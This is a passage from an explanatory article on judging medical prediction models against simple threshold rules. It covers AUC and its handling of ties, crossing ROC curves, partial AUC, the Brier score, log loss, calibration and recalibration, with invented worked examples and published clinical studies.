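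Software packages can also give different AUCs for the same data because they treat ties differently. In Muschelli's example of 169 subjects, a binary predictor had a sensitivity of 0.588 and a specificity of 0.619. Four R packages, Python's scikit-learn, SAS and one Stata command all gave an AUC of 0.604, counting each tie as half. Another Stata command, `rocreg`, gave 0.364 because it counted ties as zero. If ties counted as zero, the invented rule would have an AUC of 0.665 and the model 0.824, so the gap between them would grow from 0.06 to 0.16.

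Muschelli prefers the stricter count for naturally discrete predictors, such as the number of copies of a gene variant. He argues that the straight lines suggest combinations of sensitivity and specificity that the predictor can't achieve. To raise the invented rule's sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.75 along the line, a doctor would have to flag a random sixth of the patients with negative results, which would find 10 more cases but add about 127 false alarms. The model at a threshold of 0.3 also finds 150 cases, with 50 more false alarms than the rule. However, under the stricter count a useful test can score below 0.5 and look worse than guessing. A rule cut from a continuous measurement needs neither convention, because the real curve can be calculated from the data.

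### The rule's point against the model's curve

A simpler comparison than any of these areas is to plot the rule as a point and see whether it lies above or below the model's curve, which matches the two methods on one rate. At the rule's false positive rate, the model's sensitivity is only about 0.55, compared with 0.70 for the rule. The rule's point therefore lies well above the model's curve, even though the model has the higher AUC. The model's extra area comes from other parts of the curve, mostly at false positive rates where a doctor using the rule would never work.

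When the yes-or-no comparator is a group of doctors, each doctor is a separate dot on the ROC plot, and researchers often average the dots. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, object that this makes the doctors look worse than they are. Cautious doctors call more patients positive and stricter ones call fewer, so their dots spread along a curve, and the average of two points on a bending curve lies beneath it. Suppose that, using the invented measurement, one doctor calls only the top band positive and another calls the top three positive. Their average is a sensitivity of 0.68 at a false positive rate of 0.08, while the measurement's own curve reaches 0.75 at the same rate.

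Oakden-Rayner and Palmer instead fitted summary ROC curves, a standard method for pooling studies of a diagnostic test, to the doctors in several well-known AI papers. In a study of 22 dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a skin lesion, the averaged dermatologist fell below the model's curve, but the dermatologists' summary curve had an AUC of 0.97 (95% interval 0.96 to 0.98) against the model's 0.94. In a study of pneumonia on chest X-rays, four radiologists had a summary AUC of 0.73 (interval 0.66 to 0.83). That interval contains the model's 0.77, although the original paper had reported that the model did significantly better on another measure. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read most of the doctors' points off published figures by eye, and no single doctor could operate at every point on the summary curve. But averaging the doctors' points still biases the comparison in the model's favour,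 because the average of points on a concave ROC curve lies below the curve.

### Curves that cross

If one ROC curve lies above another everywhere, that method is better at every false positive rate and also has the higher AUC. If the curves cross, the method with the higher AUC is worse at some false positive rates. The invented measurement's curve lies above the model's up to a false positive rate of about 0.33 and below it after that. Finding 189 of the 200 cases produces 311 false alarms with the model and about 490 with the measurement, so the model is the better choice for someone who wants to find that many cases, even though its AUC is lower.

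Su, Yuan and Zhu (2013), in *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction*, explain how very different tests come to share an AUC. They describe a simplified test by two numbers, the share β of diseased patients among those it ranks highest and the fraction α of all patients over which that share lasts. With prevalence π, the area is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{(\beta-\pi)\,\alpha}{2\pi(1-\pi)}$$

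A test with a lower proportion of diseased patients at the top of its ranking can therefore match another test's AUC if it maintains that proportion over more patients. For example, among 1,000 patients with a prevalence of 20%, one test might put 90 diseased patients in its top 100 (β = 0.9, α = 0.1) and another 110 in its top 200 (β = 0.55, α = 0.2). Both have an AUC of 0.719, but a clinic that can examine only 100 people would find 90 cases with the first test and about 55 with the second.

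One response is to use the *partial AUC*, the area under the ROC curve over only the range of false-positive rates that matters. Dividing it by the width of that range gives the average sensitivity there. The comparison between the invented rule, drawn with straight lines, and the model depends on where the range ends.

| Highest false positive rate included | Rule, average sensitivity | Model, average sensitivity |
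|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 1 (the full AUC) | 0.825 | 0.887 |

Su and colleagues find the partial AUC unsatisfying because someone has to choose its limit in advance, and that choice is subjective. Van Calster and colleagues go further and see no basis for the measure in decision theory, for the same reason they distrust requirements such as "at least 90% sensitivity". Su and colleagues prefer *average precision*, the average positive predictive value as the threshold falls and sensitivity rises, which rewards a model for ranking true cases at the top. Van Calster and colleagues object to that as well, because it changes with prevalence and does not directly account for true negatives. If a doctor can say which false positive rates are tolerable, reporting the sensitivities at those rates is usually more informative than averaging them.

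### What the AUC ignores, and what its defenders value

Any change that preserves the order of the scores leaves the AUC unchanged, so the AUC can't detect calibration errors like the one Ebrahim found. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) lists this invariance among the properties that made the measure popular. Van Calster and colleagues give an extreme example with ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, which has an AUC of 0.91. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, but no woman would reach the surgeons' 10% threshold, however likely she was to have cancer.

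Defenders of the AUC value it because, unlike accuracy, it stays the same when a study adds more healthy people with the same spread of scores, and because researchers can compare models without choosing a threshold. Some researchers call the AUC misleading when a disease is rare. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, arguing that it measures how well a model separates ill people from healthy people and was never meant to measure the consequences of errors. They recommend reporting it together with calibration and clinical usefulness, and add that no AUC value is high enough by itself to show that a model is useful.

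In *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument against a critique published the year before. They say the critique used accuracy as the standard for judging the AUC, and blamed the AUC for problems that any single metric would have. They consider the AUC useful but insufficient on its own.

*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) is more critical, and its author knows of no use of the ROC curve that "coherently informs clinical decisions". The curve gives the probability of a result given disease, but a doctor needs the probability of disease given a result. This is a fair objection to using the AUC for treatment decisions, but it applies less to individual points on the curve, which give the predictive values once the prevalence is known. David Hand separately objects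 that the AUC in effect assumes different costs of error for different models, but this has less to do with the yes-or-no problem.

### Ten millimetres for a lymph node

An older case shows how easily the two versions of a rule are confused. Radiologists often treat a lymph node as suspicious for cancer when its short diameter exceeds 10 mm. Chudobiński, Świderski and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancements in Radiological Detection of Metastatic Lymph Nodes*, compared this rule with neural networks on 398 ultrasound images from one centre. Biopsy had shown cancer in 226 of the nodes. The networks were versions of ResNet-18, a fairly small image-recognition design from 2015. Some learned from the biopsy results, and others from LN-RADS, a six-level scale of suspicion on which radiologists grade a node by its size, shape, borders and internal structure.

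The rule found 138 of the 226 cancers and wrongly flagged 25 of the 172 benign nodes. The AUC of a yes-or-no rule is the mean of its sensitivity and specificity, here (0.611 + 0.855)/2 = 0.733. Chudobiński and colleagues report an AUC of 0.81 for the "10 mm SAD threshold" (SAD is the short-axis diameter). Their plot shows 10 mm and 8 mm as two points on one curve, so 0.81 appears to be the AUC of the diameter as a continuous measurement. The networks trained on the LN-RADS scale reached about 0.9, which is about 0.09 above the diameter and 0.17 above the rule.

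| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter above 10 mm | 61.1% | 85.5% | 71.6% |
| Network trained on biopsy results (narrower version) | 68.2% | 93.1% | 79.0% |
| Network trained on LN-RADS grades (more accurate version) | 78.4% | 88.5% | 82.8% |

Both networks have higher sensitivity and higher specificity than the rule, so the AUC isn't needed to show which is better. This result is good evidence against the 10 mm cut-off on these images. However, the rule used only one number per node, while the networks used the whole image. The researchers had also dropped 114 of the original 512 nodes because their images weren't good enough for machine learning, though a radiologist might still have been able to measure their diameters. The paper is inconsistent about whether the threshold for the LN-RADS networks came from the training images or the test images.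 If it came from the test images, the networks' sensitivity and specificity are somewhat inflated, but their AUC isn't affected because it uses no threshold.

### An interval that the software measured badly

The Wolff-Parkinson-White pattern is a sign on an electrocardiogram (ECG) that the heart has an extra electrical pathway, which can cause dangerous rhythms. Textbooks give three criteria: a PR interval (the delay between activation of the upper and lower chambers) below 120 milliseconds, a QRS complex (the main spike) wider than 120 milliseconds, and a delta wave (a slurred start to that spike). Altman (2026), in *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, tested these criteria and several learned models on 66,951 public recordings, of which 142 were labelled as having the pattern.

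| Method | What it received | Recordings with the pattern | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRS duration alone | Width measured by open-source software | 142 | 0.551 |
| Rule from the first two criteria | Intervals measured by the same software | 142 | 0.554 |
| Boosted trees | 782 measurements made by the ECG machine | 57 | 0.969 |
| Final model, combining two detectors | The recorded signal | 14 | 0.950 |

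Altman reports a sensitivity of 0.373 and a specificity of 0.734 for the rule, and its AUC of 0.554 is the average of the two. He had no validated detector for the delta wave, so the rule left out the most characteristic of the three signs. It caught 53 of the 142 cases and raised 17,751 false alarms. Unlike the invented measurement, QRS duration did not gain from being kept continuous. Its AUC of 0.551 is barely better than guessing, even though QRS duration is part of the definition of the pattern.

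The likely reason is that the open-source program measured QRS duration poorly. For 57 of the cases, the ECG machine had stored its own measurement, and the program's measurements had a correlation of −0.22 with the machine's. If anything, the program tended to measure wider spikes as narrower. The delta wave blurs the start of the spike, and the program apparently failed to locate it correctly in the patients the rule was meant to find.

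The hand-written rule never received the machine's measurements, so the boosted trees' success with them doesn't show that the rule is at fault rather than the measurements, as Altman concludes. He concedes elsewhere that he can't fully separate the rule's weakness from the software's. The paper doesn't test this by applying the textbook limits to the intervals that the machine recorded, on the same recordings as the boosted trees. Without that test, the gap between 0.551 and 0.969 mixes the advantage of a learned model with the advantage of better measurements.

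The AUC of the final model is also a poor guide to its performance in use. The model had an AUC of 0.950 (interval 0.89 to 1.00) on Altman's held-out test set, which had 14 cases among 6,713 recordings. At its chosen threshold, it found 8 of the 14 cases and raised 3 false alarms. AUC does not depend on the scale of the scores, so a threshold may not suit a new dataset even when the AUC is high there. In another of Altman's experiments, a detector trained on one of the two source collections had an AUC of 0.994 there and 0.963 on the other. But the score that marked the top 1% of recordings was 0.0336 in one collection and 0.0125 in the other, so a hospital that used the first threshold on the second collection would have flagged far fewer patients than it intended.

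## The Brier score and other ways of scoring probabilities

A model can rank patients well and still give most of them the wrong risk. Detecting this requires a score that compares each predicted probability with whether the patient had the disease.

The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, is the mean squared difference between the two:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

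The Brier score is the mean of (*p* − *y*)² over all patients, where *p* is a patient's predicted probability and *y* is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. The invented model gives 120 patients a probability of 0.80. The 96 who are ill each add (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 and the 24 who are healthy each add 0.64, for a total of 19.2. The other three groups add 29.7, 33.2 and 10.8. Dividing the sum for all four groups by 1,000 patients gives a Brier score of 0.093.

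*Log loss* is the main alternative. It takes the probability that the model gave to what actually happened and averages the negative logarithm:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

The model's log loss is 0.305. Predicting a risk of 0.20, the prevalence, for every patient would give a Brier score of 0.160 and a log loss of 0.500.

### Why the true probability scores best

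A scoring rule is *proper* if the true probability gives the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if no other probability does as well. The proof for the Brier score is short. Suppose a patient's true risk is *q* and the model predicts *p*. The penalty is (1 − *p*)² with probability *q* and *p*² with probability 1 − *q*, so its expected value is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

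The first term on the right doesn't depend on the prediction, and the second is zero only when *p* = *q*. Hoessly (2025) explains in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that an error of 0.1 in the predicted risk therefore adds 0.01 to the expected score, whatever the patient's true risk, and that even perfect predictions don't score 0, because *q*(1 − *q*) remains. For a patient whose true risk is 50%, the best possible expected score is 0.25.

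The mean absolute difference between prediction and outcome isn't a proper score. For a patient with a 20% risk, predicting the true probability gives an expected absolute error of 0.32, while predicting 0 gives only 0.20. Choosing models by this measure would favour those that push risks below 50% down to zero.

Log loss is also strictly proper, but the two scores penalize errors differently. Hoessly gives the example of a patient with a 10% risk and two wrong predictions, 0% and 25%. The 0% prediction has a slightly better expected Brier score (0.100 against 0.1125, where lower is better). The same prediction has an infinite expected log loss, because the patient might turn out to be ill. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected that log loss treats calling a very improbable event impossible as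 "an unforgivable sin". The opposite criticism applies to the Brier score when a disease is rare. Predicting 0.1% for a patient whose risk is 1% raises the expected Brier score by less than 0.0001 compared with a correct prediction, although the prediction is too low by a factor of ten.

### Giving a threshold rule a probability

A yes-or-no rule needs a probability for each answer before either score can be calculated. The crudest choice is 1 for a positive result and 0 for a negative one. Each correct answer then adds 0 to the Brier score and each mistake adds 1, so the score equals the error rate, which is 0.100 for the invented rule. The rule makes 100 mistakes, and any one of them is enough to make its log loss infinite. Programs often avoid this by replacing 0 with a tiny number. With 10⁻¹⁵, the rule's log loss would be about 3.5, but a different replacement would give a different figure.

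A second choice is to use the frequency of disease among patients with each result as the probability, which is 0.778 for positives and 0.073 for negatives. This lowers the Brier score to 0.087. The rule classifies every patient as before, but its results are no longer scored as certain. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) set out both codings in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* and describe the 0-or-1 version as a miscalibrated form of the other.

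When the laboratory reports the number, there is no need to cut it at all. A logistic regression with one variable turns the measurement *x* into a probability through

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bx$$

where a computer estimates *a* and *b* from past patients. A value just above the cut-off then gets a lower probability than one far above it. The invented data record only four bands, so the frequency of disease in each band (0.95, 0.56, 0.30 and 0.034) stands in for the regression. These probabilities have a Brier score of 0.073. A real regression could do slightly worse, since it assumes that the log odds rise in a straight line, or slightly better, since it also uses differences within a band.

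| Source of the probabilities | Brier score | Log loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, coded 1 or 0 | 0.100 | infinite | 0.825 |
| Rule, frequency in each group | 0.087 | 0.310 | 0.825 |
| Measurement, frequency in each band | 0.073 | 0.253 | 0.904 |
| Model | 0.093 | 0.305 | 0.887 |
| Prevalence for everyone | 0.160 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The model has a better Brier score than the rule when the rule's predictions are coded as 1 or 0, but a worse one when the rule assigns each patient the frequency of illness in their group. A paper could therefore report either the model or the rule as better without changing a single diagnosis. On log loss, the model is slightly better than the rule with group frequencies. Half of the rule's log loss comes from the 60 ill patients to whom it assigns a risk of 7.3%, whereas the model assigns its lowest risk to only 11 ill patients.

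Assel and colleagues have a worked example with the same reversal. At a prevalence of 20%, a test with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95% has a Brier score of 0.140 when coded 1 or 0 and 0.117 with group frequencies. A well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.75 falls between them, at 0.139. (Their main purpose is to argue that the Brier score doesn't measure clinical usefulness, because it ignores how much harm each kind of error does.)

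Group frequencies are the better default. A doctor who receives a positive result doesn't believe that disease is certain, and the positive predictive value is usually available. If the frequencies come from the same patients who are then scored, the rule gets a small unfair advantage. With only two frequencies and 1,000 patients, this lowers its Brier score by about 0.0005 on average. That is far too small to change the ranking here, but the advantage can matter in a study of 90 patients.

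Some published comparisons crudely code a threshold rule as risks of 0% and 100%. *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* (Schjerven, Ingeström and colleagues, 2024) followed 17,852 Norwegians whose blood pressure was below the limit for hypertension, to predict who would have hypertension 11 years later. About 24% did. One comparator was a rule that assigned a risk of 100% to people with "high normal" pressure (from 130/85 up to 140/90) and 0% to everyone else. Another was a logistic regression on age and blood pressure alone, which is a fairer comparator because it uses the whole measurement and produces real probabilities. The machine-learning models could draw on 18 features, yet the best improved only modestly on the comparators.

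### Splitting the score into parts

The reversal between the two codings comes from calibration, and the Brier score mixes calibration with two other things. Dimitriadis and colleagues write the average score as

$$\text{score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

*Uncertainty* is the Brier score from predicting the prevalence for every patient. It equals 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.160 in the example and is the same for every method tested on those patients. *Discrimination* is how much a method would improve on that score by separating patients if all its probabilities were correct. *Miscalibration* is the penalty for probabilities that don't match the observed frequencies.

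To estimate the parts, we need to know what the correct probabilities would have been. The traditional approach sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and counts the cases in each bin, but the answer can change a lot with the choice of bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues instead use *isotonic regression* to determine the bins from the data. This method sorts patients by predicted probability and calculates how often the disease occurred at each value. Wherever a higher prediction goes with a lower frequency, it merges the neighbouring groups and uses their combined frequency. It repeats this until the frequencies never fall as the predictions rise. Each patient's recalibrated probability is the final frequency in their group.

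Miscalibration and discrimination can then be calculated from three average scores. Miscalibration is the average score of the original predictions minus that of the recalibrated predictions. Discrimination is the average score from predicting the prevalence for every patient minus that of the recalibrated predictions.

Suppose someone distorts the invented model's probabilities, changing 0.80, 0.45, 0.15 and 0.022 to 0.95, 0.70, 0.30 and 0.10. The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUC stays at 0.887, but the Brier score worsens from 0.093 to 0.112. Because the observed frequencies already rise with the predictions, isotonic regression merges no groups and returns the original four probabilities.

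| Source of the probabilities | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, coded 1 or 0 | 0.100 | 0.013 | 0.073 |
| Rule, frequency in each group | 0.087 | 0 | 0.073 |
| Measurement, frequency in each band | 0.073 | 0 | 0.087 |
| Model | 0.093 | 0 | 0.067 |
| Model, distorted | 0.112 | 0.019 | 0.067 |

The rule's two codings differ only in miscalibration. The discrimination part of the Brier score is slightly higher for the rule than for the model, although the rule's AUC is lower. The rule does well on the Brier score because it puts 140 cases in a group where 78% are ill. The model does better among low-risk patients, where it separates those with a 2% risk from those with a 15% risk. This ranks many pairs correctly and so raises the AUC, but it changes squared errors only a little. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend the discrimination part as an alternative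 to the AUC.

Their example compares day-ahead forecasts of solar flares. A Korean forecast had a better Brier score than an Irish one (0.184 against 0.193). The Irish forecast separated flare days from quiet days better (discrimination 0.052 against 0.035) but was much worse calibrated (miscalibration 0.034 against 0.007). Recalibrating both forecasts would have reversed their Brier ranking. The Irish forecast already had the better log loss, because the Korean forecast's was infinite.

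This kind of recalibration can be used to diagnose problems in the predictions, but not as a competing method. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) applies it to forecasts made one to seven days ahead and notes that the regression uses the same data as the evaluation. This makes the recalibrated score somewhat too good, especially when there are few patients and many different predicted values.

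### The scaled Brier score

A Brier score of 0.093 means little until one knows how hard the patients were to predict. The *scaled Brier score* compares it with the score of the constant prevalence:

$$\text{scaled Brier score} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score}}{\text{uncertainty}} = \frac{\text{discrimination} - \text{miscalibration}}{\text{uncertainty}}$$

A scaled Brier score of 0 means the predictions are no better than assigning every patient the prevalence, 1 means they are perfect, and a negative score means they are worse than the prevalence. The model scores 0.42, or 0.30 after the distortion. The rule scores 0.375 when its results are coded as probabilities of 1 or 0, and 0.46 when each group is assigned its observed frequency of disease. The four bands score 0.54. Scaling doesn't change the order of methods tested on the same patients.

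It also doesn't make scores from different groups of patients comparable. Hoessly simulated osteoporosis from a regression in which 7% of people had the disease. Predictions equal to the true simulated risks typically had a Brier score of 0.054, a scaled score of only about 0.17, because most people's risk was close to the average. In a simulation of smoking, where the prevalence was 26%, predictions equal to the true risks scored 0.168. Osteoporosis predictions that were 0.1 too high for everyone scored 0.064, which looks far better than the score for the true smoking risks.

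A poorly calibrated model can still have a low Brier score if it discriminates well or the disease is rare. Van Calster and colleagues prefer to report calibration and discrimination separately, although they find scores of this kind convenient for comparing models on the same data.

### Checking and repairing calibration

Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration. The first requires the average prediction to match the prevalence. The distorted model fails this because its probabilities add up to 326 expected cases when there are 200. The second also requires that the predictions aren't too extreme or too close to the average. The third requires predicted and observed risk to match at every predicted value. A calibration plot, which shows observed frequency against predicted probability, is the usual check.

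The fourth and strictest level requires the right risk for every combination of the patient's characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues consider unachievable in practice. The rule with group frequencies meets the third level perfectly but fails the fourth, because it gives the same 7.3% risk to patients just below the cut-off, whose risk is 30%, and to those well below it, whose risk is 3.4%. The four bands score better than the rule because the Brier score penalises this failure.

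*Recalibration* corrects a model's probabilities without refitting the model. The simplest version multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. *Minding non-collapsibility of odds ratios when recalibrating risk prediction models* (2021) gives the example of a model from a population with a risk of 25% (odds of 1/3) that moves to one with a risk of 20% (odds of 1/4), so the factor is 3/4. The article also describes a model of pain after surgery, from a sample in which 62.0% of patients had pain. In a new sample, the model predicted an average risk of 57.7%, but 36.1% of patients had pain. Multiplying the odds by a single factor greatly improved the model's calibration.

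Logistic recalibration, which is close to what machine-learning researchers call *Platt scaling*, corrects the spread as well:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For the distorted model, *a* is about −1.2 and *b* is about 0.96, and the Brier score returns to about 0.093. Because *b* is positive, this recalibration can't change the order of the patients or the AUC. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can follow any rising curve, but *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability* (2026) warns that it may overfit a small calibration set and create ties that disturb the ranking.

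*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on which recalibration method to use. It compares dozens of methods by how much they improved proper scores in nearly 2,000 experiments on data tables and images. Smooth functions did better than methods that sort predictions into bins. General-purpose learning programs such as boosted trees recalibrated poorly unless designed for the task.

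All of these methods except a simple shift, which needs only the new population's prevalence, require patients with known diagnoses. These can't be the patients used to train the model, because a flexible model fits them too closely and its errors on them are smaller than they would be on new patients. They can't be the test patients either, because the final score would then look too good. They should also resemble the patients on whom doctors will use the model, as the 500 local patients in Ebrahim's recalibration did.

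When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities of ADNEX, they used logistic recalibration and published every measure before and after.

| Measure for ADNEX | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Scaled Brier score | 0.469 | 0.526 |
| Accuracy at a 10% threshold | 0.794 | 0.691 |
| Sensitivity at a 10% threshold | 0.954 | 0.984 |
| Specificity at a 10% threshold | 0.643 | 0.415 |

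One correction left the AUC unchanged, improved the Brier score and cut accuracy by ten points. Accuracy fell because a 10% threshold produces extra false alarms. The improvement in the Brier score is overstated, since the researchers fitted the correction to the same 894 women on whom they measured it. The overstatement should be small because they fitted only two numbers.

### Recalibrating both methods or neither

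Replacing the rule's 1 and 0 with group frequencies recalibrates the rule. If a study recalibrates only one of the two methods, the difference between their scores partly reflects the recalibration. The distorted model and the rule coded 1 or 0 show how large this effect can be.

| Recalibrated methods | Rule | Distorted model | Better Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.100 | 0.112 | Rule |
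| Model only | 0.100 | 0.093 | Model |
| Rule only | 0.087 | 0.112 | Rule |
| Both | 0.087 | 0.093 | Rule |

The model wins only when it is recalibrated and the threshold rule is not. Recalibrating only the model is an easy mistake to make, because recalibrating models is routine and few people think of a cut-off as having probabilities to correct. Schjerven and colleagues did something similar in the Norwegian hypertension study. They recalibrated the Framingham risk model, an older American formula, to the Norwegian data, but left the blood-pressure rule's probabilities at 100% and 0%. The recalibrated Framingham model beat both simple comparators and came close to the best machine-learning models. Comparing it with the blood-pressure rule therefore can't show how much of the gap in Brier score comes from the recalibration. The logistic regression on age and blood pressure doesn't have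 this problem, because Schjerven and colleagues fitted it to Norwegian patients.

*Comparative study of four sarcopenia-related risk prediction models* makes a more even comparison, because all four of its risk scores were recalibrated in the same way. The scores were used to detect a positive result on SARC-F, a screening questionnaire for muscle loss, in patients with colorectal cancer. The recalibration was fitted on nine tenths of the patients and applied to the remaining tenth, ten times over. After recalibration, the Brier scores ranged from 0.088 to 0.130, and the best risk score was significantly better than the other three. One of the four was reversed, with higher values in patients who were less likely to screen positive.

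Leaving both methods uncorrected is also fair if a hospital wants to know how they would perform when first introduced, with no local data. The rule should then use the predictive values from the study that proposed it, just as the model uses the probabilities it learned elsewhere.

### Probability scores for adrenal tumours

Pamporaki, Pommer and colleagues (2025), in *Utility of disease probability scores to guide decision-making during screening for phaeochromocytoma*, tested whether a disease probability helps doctors interpret blood tests for phaeochromocytoma and paraganglioma. They weren't trying to improve the yes-or-no answer, which was already good. In their test patients, the upper cut-offs for metanephrines and methoxytyramine had a sensitivity of 98.1% and a specificity of 95.3%.

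The first 2,046 patients came from six specialist centres, and the researchers split them at random into 1,430 for training and 616 for internal testing. The 1,641 patients for external validation came from Groningen in the Netherlands and the National Institutes of Health in the United States. In these patients, the five models had balanced accuracies between 0.959 and 0.977. The cut-offs' sensitivity and specificity averaged 0.967, although that figure also includes the internal test patients. The models and the cut-offs were about equally good as yes-or-no tests.

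The models' probabilities were much less alike. The threshold with the highest Youden index was 0.073 for the support vector machine, 0.097 for logistic regression, 0.119 for the neural network, 0.180 for the random forest and 0.888 for naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the inputs as independent. For a calibrated model, this threshold should be close to the prevalence, and all five models were applied to the same patients, so they can't all have been well calibrated. Some of the variation could be chance, because models that separate patients this sharply give few of them intermediate probabilities, but chance is unlikely to explain 0.888. The study measured performance by AUC, sensitivity, specificity, accuracy, balanced accuracy and the F1 score (which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value), none of which tests calibration.

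Pamporaki and colleagues instead chose between the models by ranking them on the usual measures, on agreement with the four most accurate of ten specialists, and on how stable the probabilities were when 12 laboratories analysed identical blood samples from 100 patients. The neural network came first by a wide margin. The stability test is worth copying, because a probability that changes with the laboratory is of little use to a doctor. Agreement with specialists is a weaker reason to choose a model meant to improve on their judgement.

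The ten specialists then sorted the test patients into six categories, from "highly unlikely" to "clear" disease. They disagreed most about borderline patients, whose results were slightly or moderately above the cut-offs. In every category, the network gave higher probabilities to patients who had a tumour than to those who didn't. The median probability for patients with a tumour was 59 times that for patients without one in the "possible" category, and 1.7 times in the "clear" category.

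The researchers also looked at the patients the specialists disagreed about most. Of 115 such patients without a tumour, 77 had a probability below 0.03. Of 183 with a tumour, 178 were above 0.03 and 81 were above 0.99. The graded probability therefore added information for the patients where a cut-off gives least. Five patients with tumours still fell below 0.03, so it wouldn't have been safe to stop testing everyone with a low score.

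In the last round, the specialists saw the network's probabilities and could revise their answers. They put fewer patients with low probabilities into the two highest categories, but their other judgements improved little or not at all. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Pediatric Endocrine Tumors* (2026), a review, concludes from such results that doctors need agreed thresholds for action along with the probabilities. Pamporaki and colleagues suggest that doctors may not trust a number when they can't see how it relates to the clinical data. Without a calibration check, the specialists also had no evidence that about 12% of patients with a score of 0.12 have a tumour.

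## What each measure assumes about the cost of errors

On the invented patients, the threshold rule has the higher accuracy and, when group frequencies are used as its probabilities, the better Brier score. The model has the higher AUC and a slightly better log loss. All four measures are based on one formula for the harm done by wrong decisions, and they disagree because they weight missed cases and false alarms differently.

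### One loss behind the measures

Suppose a doctor treats everyone whose probability of disease is at least *c* = *H*/(*H* + *B*), the threshold that follows from the harm *H* of treating a healthy patient and the benefit *B* of treating an ill one. A false alarm then costs *H* and a missed case costs *B*. Only the ratio of the two affects which method is better, so we can divide both by *H* + *B*. That leaves a cost of *c* for each false alarm and 1 − *c* for each missed case, and the average loss over *n* patients is

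$$L(c) = c\,\frac{FP}{n} + (1-c)\,\frac{FN}{n}$$

At a threshold *c* of 10%, a missed case counts nine times as much as a false alarm, and at 50% they count equally. A lower threshold flags more patients, so a model's numbers of false alarms and missed cases change with *c*. The rule's output is coded as 1 or 0, so it gives 40 false alarms and 60 missed cases at every threshold, and its loss is 0.04*c* + 0.06(1 − *c*).

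The error rate is 2*L*(0.5). For the rule, *L*(0.5) is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05, so its error rate is 0.100. Balanced accuracy uses the loss at a threshold equal to the prevalence π, and equals 1 − *L*(π)/(2π(1 − π)). The rule's loss at the 20% prevalence is 0.056, so its balanced accuracy is 1 − 0.056/0.32 = 0.825. Both results match the figures given earlier.

The Brier score and log loss add up the loss over every threshold from 0 to 1. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace the result to work of the 1960s:

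$$\text{Brier score} = 2\int_0^1 L(c)\,dc \qquad\qquad \text{log loss} = \int_0^1 \frac{L(c)}{c(1-c)}\,dc$$

(The paper's theorem on the Brier score omits the factor of 2, but its proof includes it.) We can check this with the rule again. Both *c* and 1 − *c* average one half over the whole range, so the rule's Brier score is 2 × (0.02 + 0.03) = 0.100.

The integral also explains why the rule's Brier score improves to 0.087 when group frequencies replace its 1-or-0 answers. A patient with a negative result still has a 7.3% risk, so a doctor whose threshold is below 7.3% should treat that patient. A patient with a positive result has a 78% risk, so a doctor whose threshold is above 78% should not treat. With the 1-or-0 coding, both doctors follow the rule instead. The resulting extra loss, integrated over the two ends of the threshold range and doubled, is 0.013, which equals the miscalibration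 term in the split of the Brier score.

Log loss gives extra weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. It weights each doubling of the odds equally, so thresholds between 1% and 2% carry about as much weight as those between 50% and 67%. The rule coded as 1 or 0 has an infinite log loss because its loss at threshold *c* stays near 0.06 as *c* approaches 0, while the weight grows without limit.

| Measure | Thresholds that count | Rule | Model |
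|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% only | 0.900 | 0.872 |
| Balanced accuracy | The prevalence only, here 20% | 0.825 | 0.819 |
| Brier score (rule with group frequencies) | All, equally | 0.087 | 0.093 |
| Log loss (rule with group frequencies) | All, the extremes more | 0.310 | 0.305 |

The model's advantage is at low thresholds, because it identifies 500 patients whose risk is only about 2%. Of the four measures, only log loss gives low thresholds enough weight for this advantage to decide the comparison.

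Of these measures, accuracy makes the least plausible assumption for medicine, that a missed case and a false alarm are equally serious, but it is widely used. Flores and colleagues had a language model sort the evaluation measures in 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. Accuracy appeared in more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers at two of the conferences. AUC was the most common measure at the third, which is about health. Fewer than 15% of the papers used proper scoring rules such as the Brier score.

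### The dispute over AUC

AUC is the chance that an ill patient gets a higher score than a healthy one. Although this definition doesn't mention costs, Hand (2009) argued in *Measuring classifier performance* that AUC implicitly assumes costs for errors, and that these costs differ from one classifier to the next.

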